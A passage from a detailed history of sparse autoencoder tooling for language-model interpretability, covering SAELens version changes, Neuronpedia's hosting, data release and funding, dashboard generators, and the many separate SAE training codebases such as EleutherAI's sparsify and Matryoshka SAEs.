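The reconstruction cancels out, so any change in the output comes from the user's edit. If the user makes no edit, the model behaves exactly as it would without the SAE. This makes experiments on single latents cleaner, but it hides how badly the SAE reconstructs the activation, so measurements of reconstruction quality have to leave out the error term.

Version 3 broke existing scripts because the developers had moved files and renamed settings, such as `hook_point`, which became `hook_name`. They had hoped to simplify more, but to keep ghost gradients and a few other training features, they restored some of what they had cut. They removed the ability to resume an interrupted training run, which they had added earlier that month. It came back in October 2025.

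SAELens 4.0.0, released on 15 October 2024, began storing activations on disk as Hugging Face datasets, which users could also upload and share. This breaking change mostly affected people who saved activations to disk before training. Version 5.0.0 came out on 29 November.

### Version 6

The maintainers tested version 6 for longer. They published a first preview on 26 April 2025 and the finished version 6.0.0 eleven weeks later, on 14 July. In between, they also released ten updates to version 5, so users who weren't ready to switch still got fixes.

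The main change in version 6 was to the training settings. By November 2024 SAELens could train several architectures, including TopK and JumpReLU, with all their settings in one long list. Someone training a ReLU SAE would see `jumprelu_bandwidth`, which had no effect on it. Version 6 gave each architecture its own class with its own settings. Users now set k directly in a TopK configuration, where previously they had to put it inside a general-purpose setting for activation function arguments.

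Separate classes also make it easier to add an architecture without changing the others, which the maintainers gave as one of their goals in the SAELens migration guide. Another goal was to separate SAE training from the code that handles language models, so that people could also train SAEs on vision models. Some people had already done this by copying the code. The vision-model library *saev*, available on PyPI, began as a fork of Hugo Fry's code, which was itself a fork of Bloom's.

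Loading changed less. Before version 6, `from_pretrained` returned the SAE, a dictionary of settings, and an array with data on how often each latent was active. It now returns only the SAE, just as similar functions in TransformerLens and Hugging Face's library return only a model. The maintainers kept the old three-part form working with a warning and provided a separate function for users who still want all three. This was sensible because the old form had already spread well beyond their documentation. A July 2026 copy of Hugging Face's *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* still shows it in the automatic instructions for using SAELens.

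People who trained SAEs had more to rewrite:

| Before version 6 | In version 6 | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| `from_pretrained` returns three objects | returns the SAE | nothing yet, apart from a warning |
| `SAETrainingRunner` | `LanguageModelSAETrainingRunner` | nothing yet, as the old name still works |
| `expansion_factor` | `d_sae` | multiplies the factor by the activation width |
| `hook_layer` | layer taken from `hook_name` | deletes the setting |
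| k among the activation function's arguments | `k` in the TopK class | moves the value |
| choice of starting value for b_dec | always zero | accepts zero or uses an old version |
| ghost gradients, input noise, fine-tuning settings | gone | uses an old version or writes custom code |

Some of the removed settings repeated information given elsewhere and could contradict it. For example, a configuration could name layer 5 in its hook point and layer 4 in `hook_layer`. Now the layer appears only once.

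Others had come from a single contributor's experiment. In April 2024 one pull request added an alternative activation function and an option to add noise to the SAE's inputs. The noise option and the general setting for choosing an activation function stayed until version 6. Shared research code often has this problem, because an option takes little work to add, but later developers have to keep it working and new users have to work out whether it matters.

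The maintainers also removed the option to normalise the decoder, the step that Nanda had got wrong in his replication. SAELens now multiplies each latent's strength by the length of its decoder direction before adding up the penalty:

S(f) = Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

Halving f_i and doubling the length of d_i leaves their product unchanged, so training can't lower the penalty this way and there is no need to hold the length at 1. In the guide, the maintainers call this "always the right thing to do". The argument is good for an L1 penalty, but earlier advice in SAELens was just as firm. In the first package's README, Bloom wrote that he would always set ghost gradients to true, and that the starting value of b_dec should always be one of two kinds of average. Version 6 removed ghost gradients and both averages. The maintainers cleared out old settings mainly because advice about training SAEs dates quickly.

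### What simplification costs

The maintainers wrote that having so many options was confusing and daunting for new users, and that training practices had changed so fast that many of the options were outdated. This is plausible, since every extra option can interact with the others and four maintainers can't test every combination. Even so, SAELens' *Training SAEs*, written for version 6, describes the setup as having a large number of options to explore. By contrast, EleutherAI's developers advertised their own SAE library as lean and simple with few options, according to a copy of its README on GitHub.

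Most of the removed settings matter only during training, so people who only load dictionaries don't need them. But version 6 still caused these users some trouble. In September 2025, ten weeks after the release, the developers fixed the conversion of TopK dictionaries from older versions of SAELens (SAELens' *Releases*, 2025). Two weeks later they corrected the project's notebooks, which still looked up the start-of-text setting in the wrong place.

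Repeating an old training run is much harder. The imports in the first package's sample script would fail in version 6 because the files have moved. The script's names for the hook point, both batch sizes and the number of training tokens would also fail. The settings for the width, the layer number, the starting value of b_dec and the ghost gradients no longer exist. The user could keep the learning rate, the dataset and the context length.

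The script's L1 coefficient would also need checking. It was 0.00008 in the first package's sample and is 5 in the version 6 guide's sample. The two samples use different models and scale their losses and activations differently, so the values aren't interchangeable. A paper that reports only its L1 coefficient, without the SAELens version, leaves out much of what a reader needs to repeat the run.

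When a JumpReLU SAE trains, only values close to a latent's threshold can move that threshold, and the bandwidth setting controls how close they have to be. Version 6 raised the default bandwidth from 0.001 to 0.05 and the default starting threshold from 0.001 to 0.01, because the maintainers wanted the SAEs to respond more during training. A user who moved an old script to the new class and left these settings at their defaults would train a different SAE from the same data, without seeing any error.

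Installing an old version of SAELens may be enough for someone who wants to follow an old training setup and get a similar SAE. Piwheels lists every release back to 0.1.0, including 5.11.0, which came out two days before version 6. An old version probably won't repeat Bloom's GPT-2 runs exactly, because he trained those dictionaries with a mistake in the ghost gradients and, according to the commit history, was working on fixes before the first package existed. He and his colleagues also couldn't guarantee identical numbers from identical code. In May 2024 the developers removed a PyTorch setting meant to make results repeatable, because it caused errors on Nvidia graphics cards.

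An old version of SAELens also needs compatible versions of the packages it depends on, which change too. The code for SAEBench, a set of tests for comparing SAEs, will keep changing as SAELens and other libraries do, according to its PyPI page, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*. For anyone who wants to reproduce the SAEBench paper, a separate branch fixes the exact version of every package.

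## 2023 to March 2025: Neuronpedia becomes a host for other people's dictionaries

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who had built privacy and consumer apps, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. The site had no SAEs at first. Lin had asked the careers charity 80,000 Hours for advice after leaving his start-up, and its staff introduced him to William Saunders, who gave him informal guidance on what safety researchers might find useful. Lin filled the site with data that other people had published. Some of it came from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills et al., 2023), which used GPT-4 to write labels for neurons. The rest came from Neuroscope, Neel Nanda's collection of passages that activate neurons strongly.

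### The explanation game

Within three weeks Lin had turned the reference site into a game. Players read passages in which a neuron was active and wrote a short explanation of what the passages had in common, or voted for someone else's. To score a new explanation, Lin's software gave it to a language model, which predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. The score measured how closely these predictions matched the real activations. Each score cost about $0.24, which Lin paid himself, so he limited players to three new explanations a day at first and later ten.

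The game eventually had pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. This is impressive for volunteers, but they had advantages. They could see existing explanations before writing their own, and they could skip neurons that confused them. The scoring was also unreliable because it tended to ignore context. Lin's example was a neuron most active on "cat" in phrases like "blue cat" and "black cat". The best explanation would mention the colour, but "the word 'cat'" often scored higher.

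Some early players made a more basic objection, that single neurons were the wrong thing to explain. Hoagy Cunningham offered Lin directions from his group's SAEs. While the game was still running, Lin added about 3,000 latents from Cunningham, Logan Riggs and Aidan Ewart, so Neuronpedia was now hosting part of someone else's dictionary. Around 800 of the latents were only weakly active. Lin didn't have the GPUs to do more, and the researchers were short of time.

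### From game to research site

The next upload came from Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries, and nobody had asked for it. In *All of Johnny Lin's Comments + Replies*, Lin told Bloom that the first batch was already online and hoped he didn't mind. The batch held about 36,000 latents, or 12% of the full set, shown in the dashboard layout that Anthropic used for its own SAEs.

Lin came to think that the game served only "one facet of a specific research question". In early 2024 he closed it and began building tools for SAE researchers, a change of direction he credited to Bloom. According to *Announcing Neuronpedia* (2024), Lin worked full-time on engineering, design and product, while Bloom helped with high-level direction and product management. The neurons stayed on the site, and Neuronpedia's *Introduction* now lists 8.6 million of them from ten models.

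Bloom and Lin compared their plan to the shared databases that biologists use for genomes and proteins. They expected to drop some of what they built, though, whereas a genome database is supposed to last. For example, a chart made to test one hypothesis would become less useful once researchers had tested that hypothesis. They thought it would be a good sign if Neuronpedia kept making itself obsolete. This is a reasonable way to build tools for a young field, but it is awkward for anyone who cites a dashboard in a paper and needs the link to work in five years.

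They also called themselves cautiously optimistic about SAEs and hoped that, if SAEs turned out to be bad, hosting them would help researchers find out sooner.

### How a dictionary gets hosted

In 2024, researchers who wanted to put a dictionary on Neuronpedia first filled out a form that took less than five minutes. Lin and Bloom used the answers to estimate how much work each kind of SAE would need. If many people had dictionaries for the same model, or used the same variation in method, it made sense to support that model or method first.

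Next, someone had to run the language model and the dictionary over a sample of text. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 small dictionaries, Neuronpedia lists the sample as 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens, from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. A latent active on one token in 1,000 would appear about 3,100 times in that sample, but one active on one token in a million would appear only about three times. The dashboards are therefore much better evidence about common latents than about rare ones.

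A full record of every latent's activation on every token would be too big to be practical. One of Bloom's dictionaries, with 24,576 latents, would produce about 77 billion numbers on a sample of this size, or 309 GB at 32 bits each. The software therefore processes a small group of latents at a time. The record for a group of 64 takes up about 0.8 GB. For each latent, the software keeps the passages with the strongest activations, along with summaries such as the histogram, and discards the rest.

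The next step is automated interpretation, for which Neuronpedia used OpenAI's method, which Lin had modified to work with newer models and longer inputs. In the default version, the labelling model receives a list of tokens, each paired with the latent's activation on it, and writes a short description. GPT-4 Turbo described latent 23,320 of the OpenAI dictionary as responding to calls for reader engagement that use "let" followed by "us know". The dashboard names the method and model behind the label, so readers can distinguish it from one written by a person or later produced by another model. It shows no score for this label, so readers have to judge it against the passages. It also doesn't show the dictionary's configuration.

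Once the dashboards and labels are in the database, people can search them by keyword or browse a map that places similar latents near each other. Other tools need the model and the dictionary running on a GPU. A user can test a latent on a new sentence, which helps because the strongest examples can be misleading. A latent whose top passages are all about share certificates might also respond weakly to any legal document. The user can also enter a sentence to see which latents are active on it, or steer the model by strengthening a latent while it writes.

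These live tools are slower and cost more to run than a stored page. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) says the site saves the results of searches and steering because repeating them would take about ten seconds, or much longer when the GPUs are busy.

Researchers could also fetch the data with code. At first they did this by adding `/api/feature/` to a dashboard's web address, which returned the same information in a format that programs can read. Lin asked one researcher not to do this 100,000 times in a loop and offered to send the whole dataset instead.

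### sae_vis and SAEDashboard

Lin could build on an existing dashboard generator. Anthropic had published its dashboards but not a general tool for making them, so Callum McDougall wrote one. McDougall (2024) announced the library in *SAE-VIS* on 31 March 2024, although people had already been using earlier versions.

According to *sae-vis*, the library makes two kinds of page. One helps researchers who have found an interesting latent by showing the tokens on which it is most active, as Anthropic's dashboards do. The other helps researchers who want to know why a model produced a particular answer. It starts with a prompt and ranks latents by how strongly they respond to it, or by one of several other measures.

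A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team replied to *SAE-VIS* that it had saved them from writing their own. The researchers behind a set of attention SAEs had also found McDougall's original library very useful, and Lin was using it extensively for Neuronpedia. At least three groups therefore avoided writing the same code, while many of their colleagues were still writing separate training code. One reason may be that a dashboard generator is less tied to any one experiment, since few researchers who change the loss function to test an idea also need a new kind of histogram.

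McDougall's library suited a researcher looking at a few hundred latents. Neuronpedia needed dashboards for millions, so Decode Research made its own version and released it as *SAEDashboard* (2024). It works with any SAE in Decode's SAELens library, so a SAELens loader written for a new format could also supply dictionaries for dashboards.

SAEDashboard has two main modes. The first, which anyone can use, saves dashboards as an HTML file that opens in a browser. The documentation's example does this for the first 256 latents of one of Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries. A research group could therefore keep dashboards for its most important latents next to its paper, without relying on a website. The second produces files in Neuronpedia's format, with settings for the number of prompts, the number of latents to process at once, and a sparsity threshold. According to the documentation, only Decode's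 staff currently use the Neuronpedia connection, so outside researchers still depend on them to get a dictionary online.

Later versions also support cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but work across several layers of a model. Users must supply the weights, a settings file and, for some dictionaries, the mean and standard deviation of the inputs at each layer. They must also look up the TransformerLens name for the hook point.

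### Gemma Scope and 40 million dashboards

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in July 2024. Tom Lieberum, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and their colleagues had trained JumpReLU SAEs on the residual stream, attention output and MLP output of every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and on a few layers of the 27B model. The main set had more than 400 dictionaries with over 30 million latents in total, about a hundred times as many latents as Bloom's GPT-2 release.

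Few academic groups could have trained a set like this, but anyone could download one of the smaller dictionaries and run it. Finding out what its latents responded to was harder. Without a host, each user would have had to process millions of tokens and pay for a language model to write labels. Hosting saves the most work here, since one organisation can do the job once for everyone.

Decode asked for money for this work on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public. It planned to generate and label 40 million dashboards, and had finished about 20%, or roughly 8 million. The planned total was about a third larger than DeepMind's count of latents for the main set, perhaps because the two counts covered different dictionaries. Lin, Bloom and Curt Tigges made up the team. They had already agreed the amount with the funder and expected to spend all of it on computing the dashboards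 and labels. The only risk they could think of was a sudden tenfold rise in the price of computing.

Labelling latents costs far less than labelling and scoring them. Lin paid $0.24 to score each explanation in 2023, and at that price scoring 40 million labels would have cost $9.6 million. Language models became much cheaper after that, but even at a hundredth of the price, scoring just one label per latent would have cost $96,000. Costs like these could lead a host to publish labels without scores.

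The discussion under the request also shows how informal this funding was. Nanda, who had worked on Gemma Scope at DeepMind, had suggested that Decode apply, and he expected to pay for at least part of the work. Austin Chen also supported the grant, but he called the write-up "a bit sparse" and asked Decode to publish and link the dashboards when they were done. Lin apologised and added a list of the dictionaries. He had held back details in case DeepMind wanted them kept private, then realised that the project was already public. Nanda's double role was probably good for users, since he knew the dictionaries well enough to judge whether the dashboards were worth paying for. But it also makes the grant weak evidence that anyone outside the group that made the dictionaries wanted the dashboards.

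### Decode Research and its funders

Lin and Bloom's collaboration grew into an organisation called Decode Research. Its donation page, *Decode: Neuronpedia, SAELens, and more*, presents the website and the library together under the Decode name. The organisation was tiny. The Gemma Scope request names three people, and in January 2025 Neuronpedia still described Lin as the site's primary contributor.

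The team changed after March 2025. A funder commenting on Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research projects* was sad that Tigges, the main person on the small team with a research background, had decided to leave. The funder had encouraged David Chanin, already a SAELens maintainer, to apply for funding to get more involved, and granted his request in full.

Decode's fiscal sponsor is Ashgro Inc. A fiscal sponsor receives donations and handles legal and financial administration for a project, so that the project doesn't have to set up its own charity. Ashgro also sponsors other AI safety projects. In their report on Long-Term Future Fund grants, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues list $121,575 that went through Ashgro to the video maker Robert Miles and $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains AI safety websites.

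The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks to humanity's future, was also an early supporter of Neuronpedia. Lin first paid for the site himself, then received a three-month grant from an effective altruism fund, and went back to using his own money as it ran out. The Long-Term Future Fund had provided a year of funding by the 2024 announcement. In March 2025 Lin also thanked the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, contributed at least indirectly, because it had matched donations to the Long-Term Future Fund two to one.

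The same fund had also paid for separate codebases. In October 2023 it awarded $40,000 to Riggs (listed as Logan Smith), $35,923 to Cunningham and $7,929 to Ewart, who all worked on the `sparse_coding` project. Two months earlier it had given Bryce Meyer $50,000 to build open-source interpretability tools for other researchers. These grants were small, and those to the sparse coding group were for research, with code as a by-product. A six-month stipend suits a paper, but a hosting site still has server bills after the paper is finished.

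The fund also decided to be stricter with interpretability grants, because it thought other funders and employers were giving the field more attention. Zhang and colleagues called this a mild to moderate change and remained optimistic about the research. Still, it was a risk for Neuronpedia, which had no income of its own. The site carried no adverts and, according to its January 2025 terms, had no plans to make money. The terms also offered "zero warranty" and no guarantee that anything on the site would work correctly.

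### The code and data become public

On 31 March 2025 Lin released Neuronpedia's code, along with more than 4 TB of data. The data covered 11 models and more than 60 million latents and similar items, with over 50 million explanations and 3 billion activation records. That averages about 50 activation records and 67 kB of data per item. There were roughly 10 million fewer explanations than items, so at least some items had none.

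The release took two months to prepare. Lin and his colleagues put most major changes on hold while they cleaned up and documented the code. Before that, the database's structure had sometimes changed significantly from one week to the next, which would have made running a separate copy very hard.

Lin said they did it because each collaboration with a research group added something to the site for everyone, but Decode's few engineers had to build it and then spend time checking the details with the researchers. Adding AxBench, for instance, also meant building a way to search "concepts", an alternative to SAE latents. Lin hoped researchers would now write the technical parts themselves and leave the interface and scaling to Decode. In the near term, though, he expected his team to keep doing most of the work, and he thought the biggest risk was that outsiders would find the code too poorly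 documented or organised to use.

Self-hosting means running a copy of Neuronpedia on one's own computers or cloud account. A group that self-hosts can study a private model without uploading anything to the public site. It can also replace parts of Neuronpedia, such as the server that runs the language models, as long as the new part accepts the same requests. Researchers with their own dictionaries can export the activations, explanations and metadata, but they rely on Decode to add them to the public data for others to import.

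The release also gives users some protection if neuronpedia.org ever closes, but different parts of the site would be easier or harder to restore:

| Part of the site | What someone would need to restore it |
|---|---|
| Top passages and labels | a copy of the exported data |
| Search and dashboard pages | the exported data and the Neuronpedia code |
| Testing new text and steering | the code, a GPU, the language model and the SAE weights |
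| Links in published papers | control of the old web address, or a list matching old links to new ones |

The exports are most useful for their labels, which are hard to recreate, and less useful for answering new questions. They store only the passages where a latent activated most strongly, so a researcher who wants to know how often it activates weakly on ordinary text has to run the dictionary again.

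Someone also has to make the copy before it is needed, because Decode runs both the website and the public data store, and a loss of funding could close both at once. Even a self-hosted copy may depend on Decode, because Lin's team offers a demonstration database and model servers that new installations can connect to. If a group relied on those, its dashboards would stop working when Decode's servers did. A full copy takes up 4 TB, which fits on a single large hard drive, so a university library or another research group could keep one fairly cheaply.

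## Mid-2024 to 2025: new repositories keep appearing

While SAELens and Neuronpedia were growing, other groups kept publishing their own training code. By November 2025 there were at least 20 separate public codebases for training SAEs. The real number is probably much higher, because every available list omits some.

### How many there were

The figure of 20 covers public repositories with their own code for training an SAE, or a close relative such as a transcoder, on another neural network's activations or embeddings (vectors that each represent a whole text or image). It excludes forks, lightly edited copies, and projects that only analyse other people's dictionaries. It also excludes older autoencoder code, such as code for training sparse autoencoders to recognise handwritten digits, which people were doing years before anyone tried them on language models.

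GitHub lets owners label their repositories with topics. A November 2025 copy of Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub topics* has 37 repositories under `sparse-autoencoder`. Fourteen have nothing to do with interpreting models, including a set of TensorFlow examples that nobody had changed for eight years and a Ruby programming tool called "matryoshka". Three more are reading lists. Judging by their names and descriptions, seven of the remaining 20 clearly include training code, and most of the others test, display or apply dictionaries.

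The topic list also lacks the best-known projects. SAELens, `dictionary_learning`, and the repositories of OpenAI and EleutherAI are absent, presumably because their owners never added the label. OpenMOSS did label its repository, *language-model-saes* (2024), but used the plural, `sparse-autoencoders`. Ecosyste.ms's copy is incomplete even for the singular label. It lacks the code for the paper "Beyond Matryoshka", which is among the first 20 entries on GitHub's topic page.

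Curated lists go out of date quickly. The GitHub user chrisliu298 (2024) collected 17 papers in *Awesome Sparse Autoencoders* and asked readers to send in anything missing. The user created the list on 5 August 2024 and last updated it on 11 September. Only one paper has code links, which lead to OpenAI's and EleutherAI's repositories. The entry for Tim Lawson and colleagues' multi-layer SAEs has no code link, although Lawson's code is on the topic page.

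Counting Hugging Face tags gives the number of tagged dictionaries, and one codebase can produce hundreds. The count also leaves out uploads without metadata, such as *msae-32k-2L-mlp_in-v1*, which its owner trained with `dictionary_learning`. Code links in papers are better evidence, but someone has to check each one. For example, the repository *sae-for-vlm* accompanies a paper on vision-language models and uses the SAE implementation from `dictionary_learning`.

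Including forks would make the total much larger. EleutherAI's repository had 54 forks in January 2025 and OpenAI's had 46 that March, though many of these are probably bookmarks. One copy of EleutherAI's code under another GitHub account has 149 commits and no stars. Some copies contain new work and are harder to classify. AlignmentResearch's *K-Sparse Autoencoders for Mamba* is a fork of a project that adapted EleutherAI's library to Mamba, a type of language model that works differently from a transformer, and most of its README matches EleutherAI's word for word.

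The 20 codebases are the five from 2023 and early 2024, four from organisations (OpenMOSS, EleutherAI, OpenAI and Apollo Research), three that researchers published for new methods, the seven from the topic list, and Overcomplete, a library for vision models. The three method repositories are for BatchTopK and two versions of Matryoshka SAEs, one for language models and one for CLIP, an image-and-text model. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced the CLIP version.

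The table lists the 15 newer codebases. It also includes the Mamba adaptation and the company Goodfire, which released weights without mentioning any training code, but neither counts towards the total. A dash means the project pages and public indexes don't give a clear answer. Approximate dates are based on ages such as "10 months ago" on Ecosyste.ms.

| Codebase | Public by | Last change found | What it trains | Released weights | Loads in SAELens |
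|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMOSS `Language-Model-SAEs`, now `llamascopium` | 19 March 2024 | April 2026 | many types, including TopK and JumpReLU | Llama 3.1 8B and others | yes, for Llama Scope |
| Apollo Research `e2e_sae` | May 2024 | — | end-to-end SAEs | GPT-2 small | probably |
| EleutherAI `sae`, now `sparsify` | 24 May 2024 | November 2025 | TopK SAEs, transcoders | Llama 3 8B, Pythia-160M, SmolLM2 | — |
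| OpenAI `sparse_autoencoder` | 12 June 2024 | July 2024 | TopK | GPT-2 small | yes |
| `BatchTopK` | 2024 | — | BatchTopK | — | — |
| `sae-k-sparse-mamba` (not counted) | 2024 | 2024 | TopK for Mamba | — | — |
| `mlsae` | — | about January 2025 | one SAE for several layers | — | — |
| Goodfire (weights only, not counted) | 10 January 2025 | — | — | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | yes |
| `MSAE` | February 2025 | — | Matryoshka for CLIP | — | — |
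| Matryoshka SAEs for language models | March 2025 | — | Matryoshka with BatchTopK | — | — |
| `embedding-scope` | — | about February 2025 | SAEs on embeddings | — | — |
| `llama3_interpretability_sae` | — | about March 2025 | SAEs for Llama 3.2 | — | — |
| `scaling-monosemanticity-llama` | — | about April 2025 | replication of Anthropic's work on Llama | — | — |
| `model-crosscoders` | — | about April 2025 | crosscoders | — | — |
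| `Language-Modelling` | — | about August 2025 | SAEs, among other exercises | — | — |
| `CompresSAE` | — | about November 2025 | compressed embeddings for recommender systems | — | — |
| `Overcomplete` | — | — | SAEs for vision models | — | — |

Despite the number of codebases, a newcomer who wanted a general tool in 2025 had only four realistic choices, which were SAELens, `dictionary_learning`, EleutherAI's library and OpenMOSS's. Several of the others were each written for a single paper, and `model-crosscoders` was the final project for a university course. (A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for several layers or models.)

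### What the organisations released

Gao and colleagues released OpenAI's repository with their TopK paper. According to OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders* (2024), the company created it on 12 June 2024 and, as of March 2025, had not changed it since 19 July 2024. By then the repository had 445 stars and six open issues. It contains training code, a viewer, and a way to download dictionaries for five places in each layer of GPT-2 small, or 60 dictionaries at each width. OpenAI had its own names for these places, so the README includes a table that translates them into TransformerLens's names. For example, OpenAI's `resid_post_attn` is `hook_resid_mid` in TransformerLens.

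Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published its end-to-end SAEs at about the same time. These are trained to preserve the model's final predictions, rather than to reproduce an activation as ordinary SAEs are. Each training step has to run the rest of the model, so a codebase that treats activations as a fixed dataset would need major changes to support this method. SAELens can probably load Apollo's GPT-2 dictionaries, because Neuronpedia hosts them and uses SAELens to make its dashboards.

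OpenMOSS released far more dictionaries. Its Llama Scope set has 256, covering every layer and sublayer of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents each. An early copy of fnlp's *Llama Scope* model card lists support in SAELens and Neuronpedia as "In progress", so the team intended from the start for people to be able to use the dictionaries without its library.

OpenMOSS's library, *Llamascopium*, has grown to cover several relatives of the SAE, including crosscoders, cross-layer transcoders and Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention layers. It also has its own web interface for browsing latents. When OpenMOSS renamed the package, it kept a small one under the old name, *lm-saes* (PyPI, 2026), that installs the new one and passes everything through to it, so old scripts that import `lm_saes` can keep working.

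Goodfire sells access to interpretability tools. In January 2025 it published one dictionary for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with an L0 of 91, and another for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, with an L0 of 121. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* cites an Anthropic update as the design's starting point and directs users to documentation for Ember, Goodfire's own service. Few academic groups could train an SAE on a model with 70 billion parameters, so the weights were valuable even without the code. But SAELens users had to write their own loader for them until 27 October 2025, more than nine months later.

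### EleutherAI's reasons for a separate library

EleutherAI's developers explained their choices more openly than most. Their *sparsify* repository (2024) dates from 24 May 2024, when the SAELens package was seven weeks old. Four days later, a new version of SAELens broke existing scripts. Nobody could have been sure then that SAELens would become the shared library.

EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* describes a library that computes activations during training and never saves them, which gives it "zero storage overhead". Saving activations from a large model would take a lot of storage. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and its residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide. At 16 bits per number, saving the residual stream after every layer takes about 262 kB per token, or 262 TB for a billion tokens.

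The developers also admit a drawback. If a researcher compares ten sparsity settings in separate runs, the model has to process the same text ten times, whereas saving the activations would require only one pass. They wrote that they might add saving as an option, and this was still on their to-do list in the version they published on 17 November 2025.

EleutherAI's developers name SAELens in their README as an example of a library that saves activations to disk, but Bloom's code computed them during training from the beginning, and saving them was optional. The two projects differed less on storage than the README suggests, so storage alone doesn't justify a separate library.

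Training on every layer at once is a better reason. The early README that survives in the Mamba copy presents this as a difference from other libraries, which made users choose a single layer. Getting activations from layer 20 requires running the first 20 layers, so training on each of Llama's 32 layers in a separate run means computing 1 + 2 + … + 32 = 528 layers per token. A joint run computes only 32, which cuts the language model's computation by about 94%. Training the SAEs themselves takes the same amount of compute either way.

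Joint training also needs a lot of memory. EleutherAI's dictionaries for Llama 3 8B have 32 latents for each input dimension, or 131,072 in total. Each dictionary has about 1.07 billion parameters and takes up 4.3 GB at 32 bits, so a set for all 32 layers takes up 137 GB, before counting the extra memory that training needs. By default, the library puts a copy of every SAE on every GPU, which the developers describe as "very memory inefficient". They recommend an option that gives each GPU the SAEs for different layers, which let them train on every second layer of Llama 3 8B using eight GPUs and no more than 48 GB on each. This option requires the number of layers to be a multiple of the number of GPUs.

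The other stated reason is that EleutherAI uses TopK instead of an L1 penalty. Its developers consider TopK better without any trade-off, so they "do not plan on supporting" L1. Leaving L1 out simplifies the code considerably, because there is no penalty coefficient to tune and no need to control the length of the decoder directions.

A shared library can't drop a method so easily, because some users need it to repeat old experiments or compare new SAEs with old ones. The SAELens training guide still covers L1 and TopK SAEs but labels both as legacy architectures. EleutherAI was probably right to leave out L1, but TopK, the alternative it preferred, didn't stay ahead for long either.

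The library started lean, but by late 2025 it could also train transcoders and had experimental options for end-to-end training, a gradually falling k, and another activation function. The developers also renamed the Python package from `sae` to `sparsify`, which breaks any script that imports the old name. According to piwheels' *eai-sparsify* (2025), the first installable package under the new name came out on 16 April 2025, almost eleven months after the repository.

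### Other reasons for writing separate code

Owning a library made it easier for EleutherAI to try new architectures. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found that transcoder latents were significantly more interpretable than SAE latents from the same model and data. They also proposed a skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from the input x to the predicted output ŷ:

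ŷ = W_dec f + W_skip x + b_dec

The latents then only have to account for what the linear path can't. The team added one matrix, W_skip, to code it already controlled. A loader written for ordinary transcoders doesn't support W_skip, so another library would need new code to run the resulting transcoders.

Adam Karvonen made a similar case for `dictionary_learning`, recommending it for experiments because a researcher can add a new type of SAE in a single file of about 350 lines. He acknowledged that it had fewer features than SAELens and, unlike EleutherAI's library, did not support training on several GPUs. But training six SAEs with about 16,000 latents each on Gemma 2 2B took roughly six hours on a consumer graphics card and cost about $1.20.

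According to its release notes, SAELens was harder to extend until version 6 separated its architectures, and documentation for writing a custom SAE was added only in October 2025. Most of the codebases in the table already existed by then.

Hardware mattered too. OpenMOSS's library can split both training and analysis across many processors, and it runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. Code like this takes a lot of work to maintain, and SAELens' four maintainers might not have had the machines to test it.

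Separate repositories don't always mean that people worked in isolation. OpenMOSS started on 19 March 2024, before there was a SAELens package to contribute to, but Ge, Shu and colleagues (2024) write in *OpenMoss Language Model Sparse Autoencoders* that Bloom's earlier project "highly inspired" the design of their pipeline, including the configuration and some training details.

Paper deadlines probably explain many of the smaller projects, although none of the groups above gives them as a reason. A researcher with a deadline has to make a new loss function work once, on one model. Adding it to a shared library also requires tests, documentation, and changes a reviewer asks for. That work mostly benefits other people, may continue after the deadline, and is unlikely to earn credit from a conference. OpenAI's 37 days of activity fit this pattern, as does `mlsae`, whose last recorded change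 came about four months after the paper.

### How Matryoshka SAEs reached SAELens

SAELens added Matryoshka SAEs about seven months after they appeared in their own repository. These SAEs address feature absorption, which can happen when an SAE has, for example, one latent for words beginning with L and another for the word "lion". Because the sparsity limit favors using few latents, the "lion" latent may also come to encode that the word begins with L. The general latent then fails to activate on "lion", so anyone using it to find words beginning with L will miss that one.

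*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* proposed dividing the latents into nested groups, like Russian dolls. If the groups contain the first m₁, m₂, … latents, training adds up a reconstruction error for each:

L = Σᵢ ‖x − (W_dec[1…mᵢ] f[1…mᵢ] + b_dec)‖²

The smallest group has to reconstruct x without the later latents, so general information can't be encoded only in those more specific latents. On Gemma 2 2B, these SAEs had much lower absorption than ordinary BatchTopK SAEs. They reconstructed activations less well but had a similar effect on the language model's predictions.

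The formal paper, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, followed in March 2025. Another researcher had been training similar SAEs on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and the CLIP version had appeared in February. Karvonen and his co-developers then added the method to `dictionary_learning`.

People could load Matryoshka dictionaries in SAELens before they could train them there, because the nesting affects only the training loss and the finished SAE runs like any other. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* announced SAEs for every residual stream layer of two Gemma 2 models and Gemma 3 1B, all loadable through SAELens. The researchers trained them partly because they had money left over for computing. The post's sample code still takes the first of several returned objects, so it probably predates SAELens version 6 in July 2025.

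The researchers had trained these dictionaries with "a modified version of SAELens". The release names end in "dc", probably for David Chanin, a SAELens maintainer. If so, even a maintainer found it easier to experiment in a private copy first and merge the method later.

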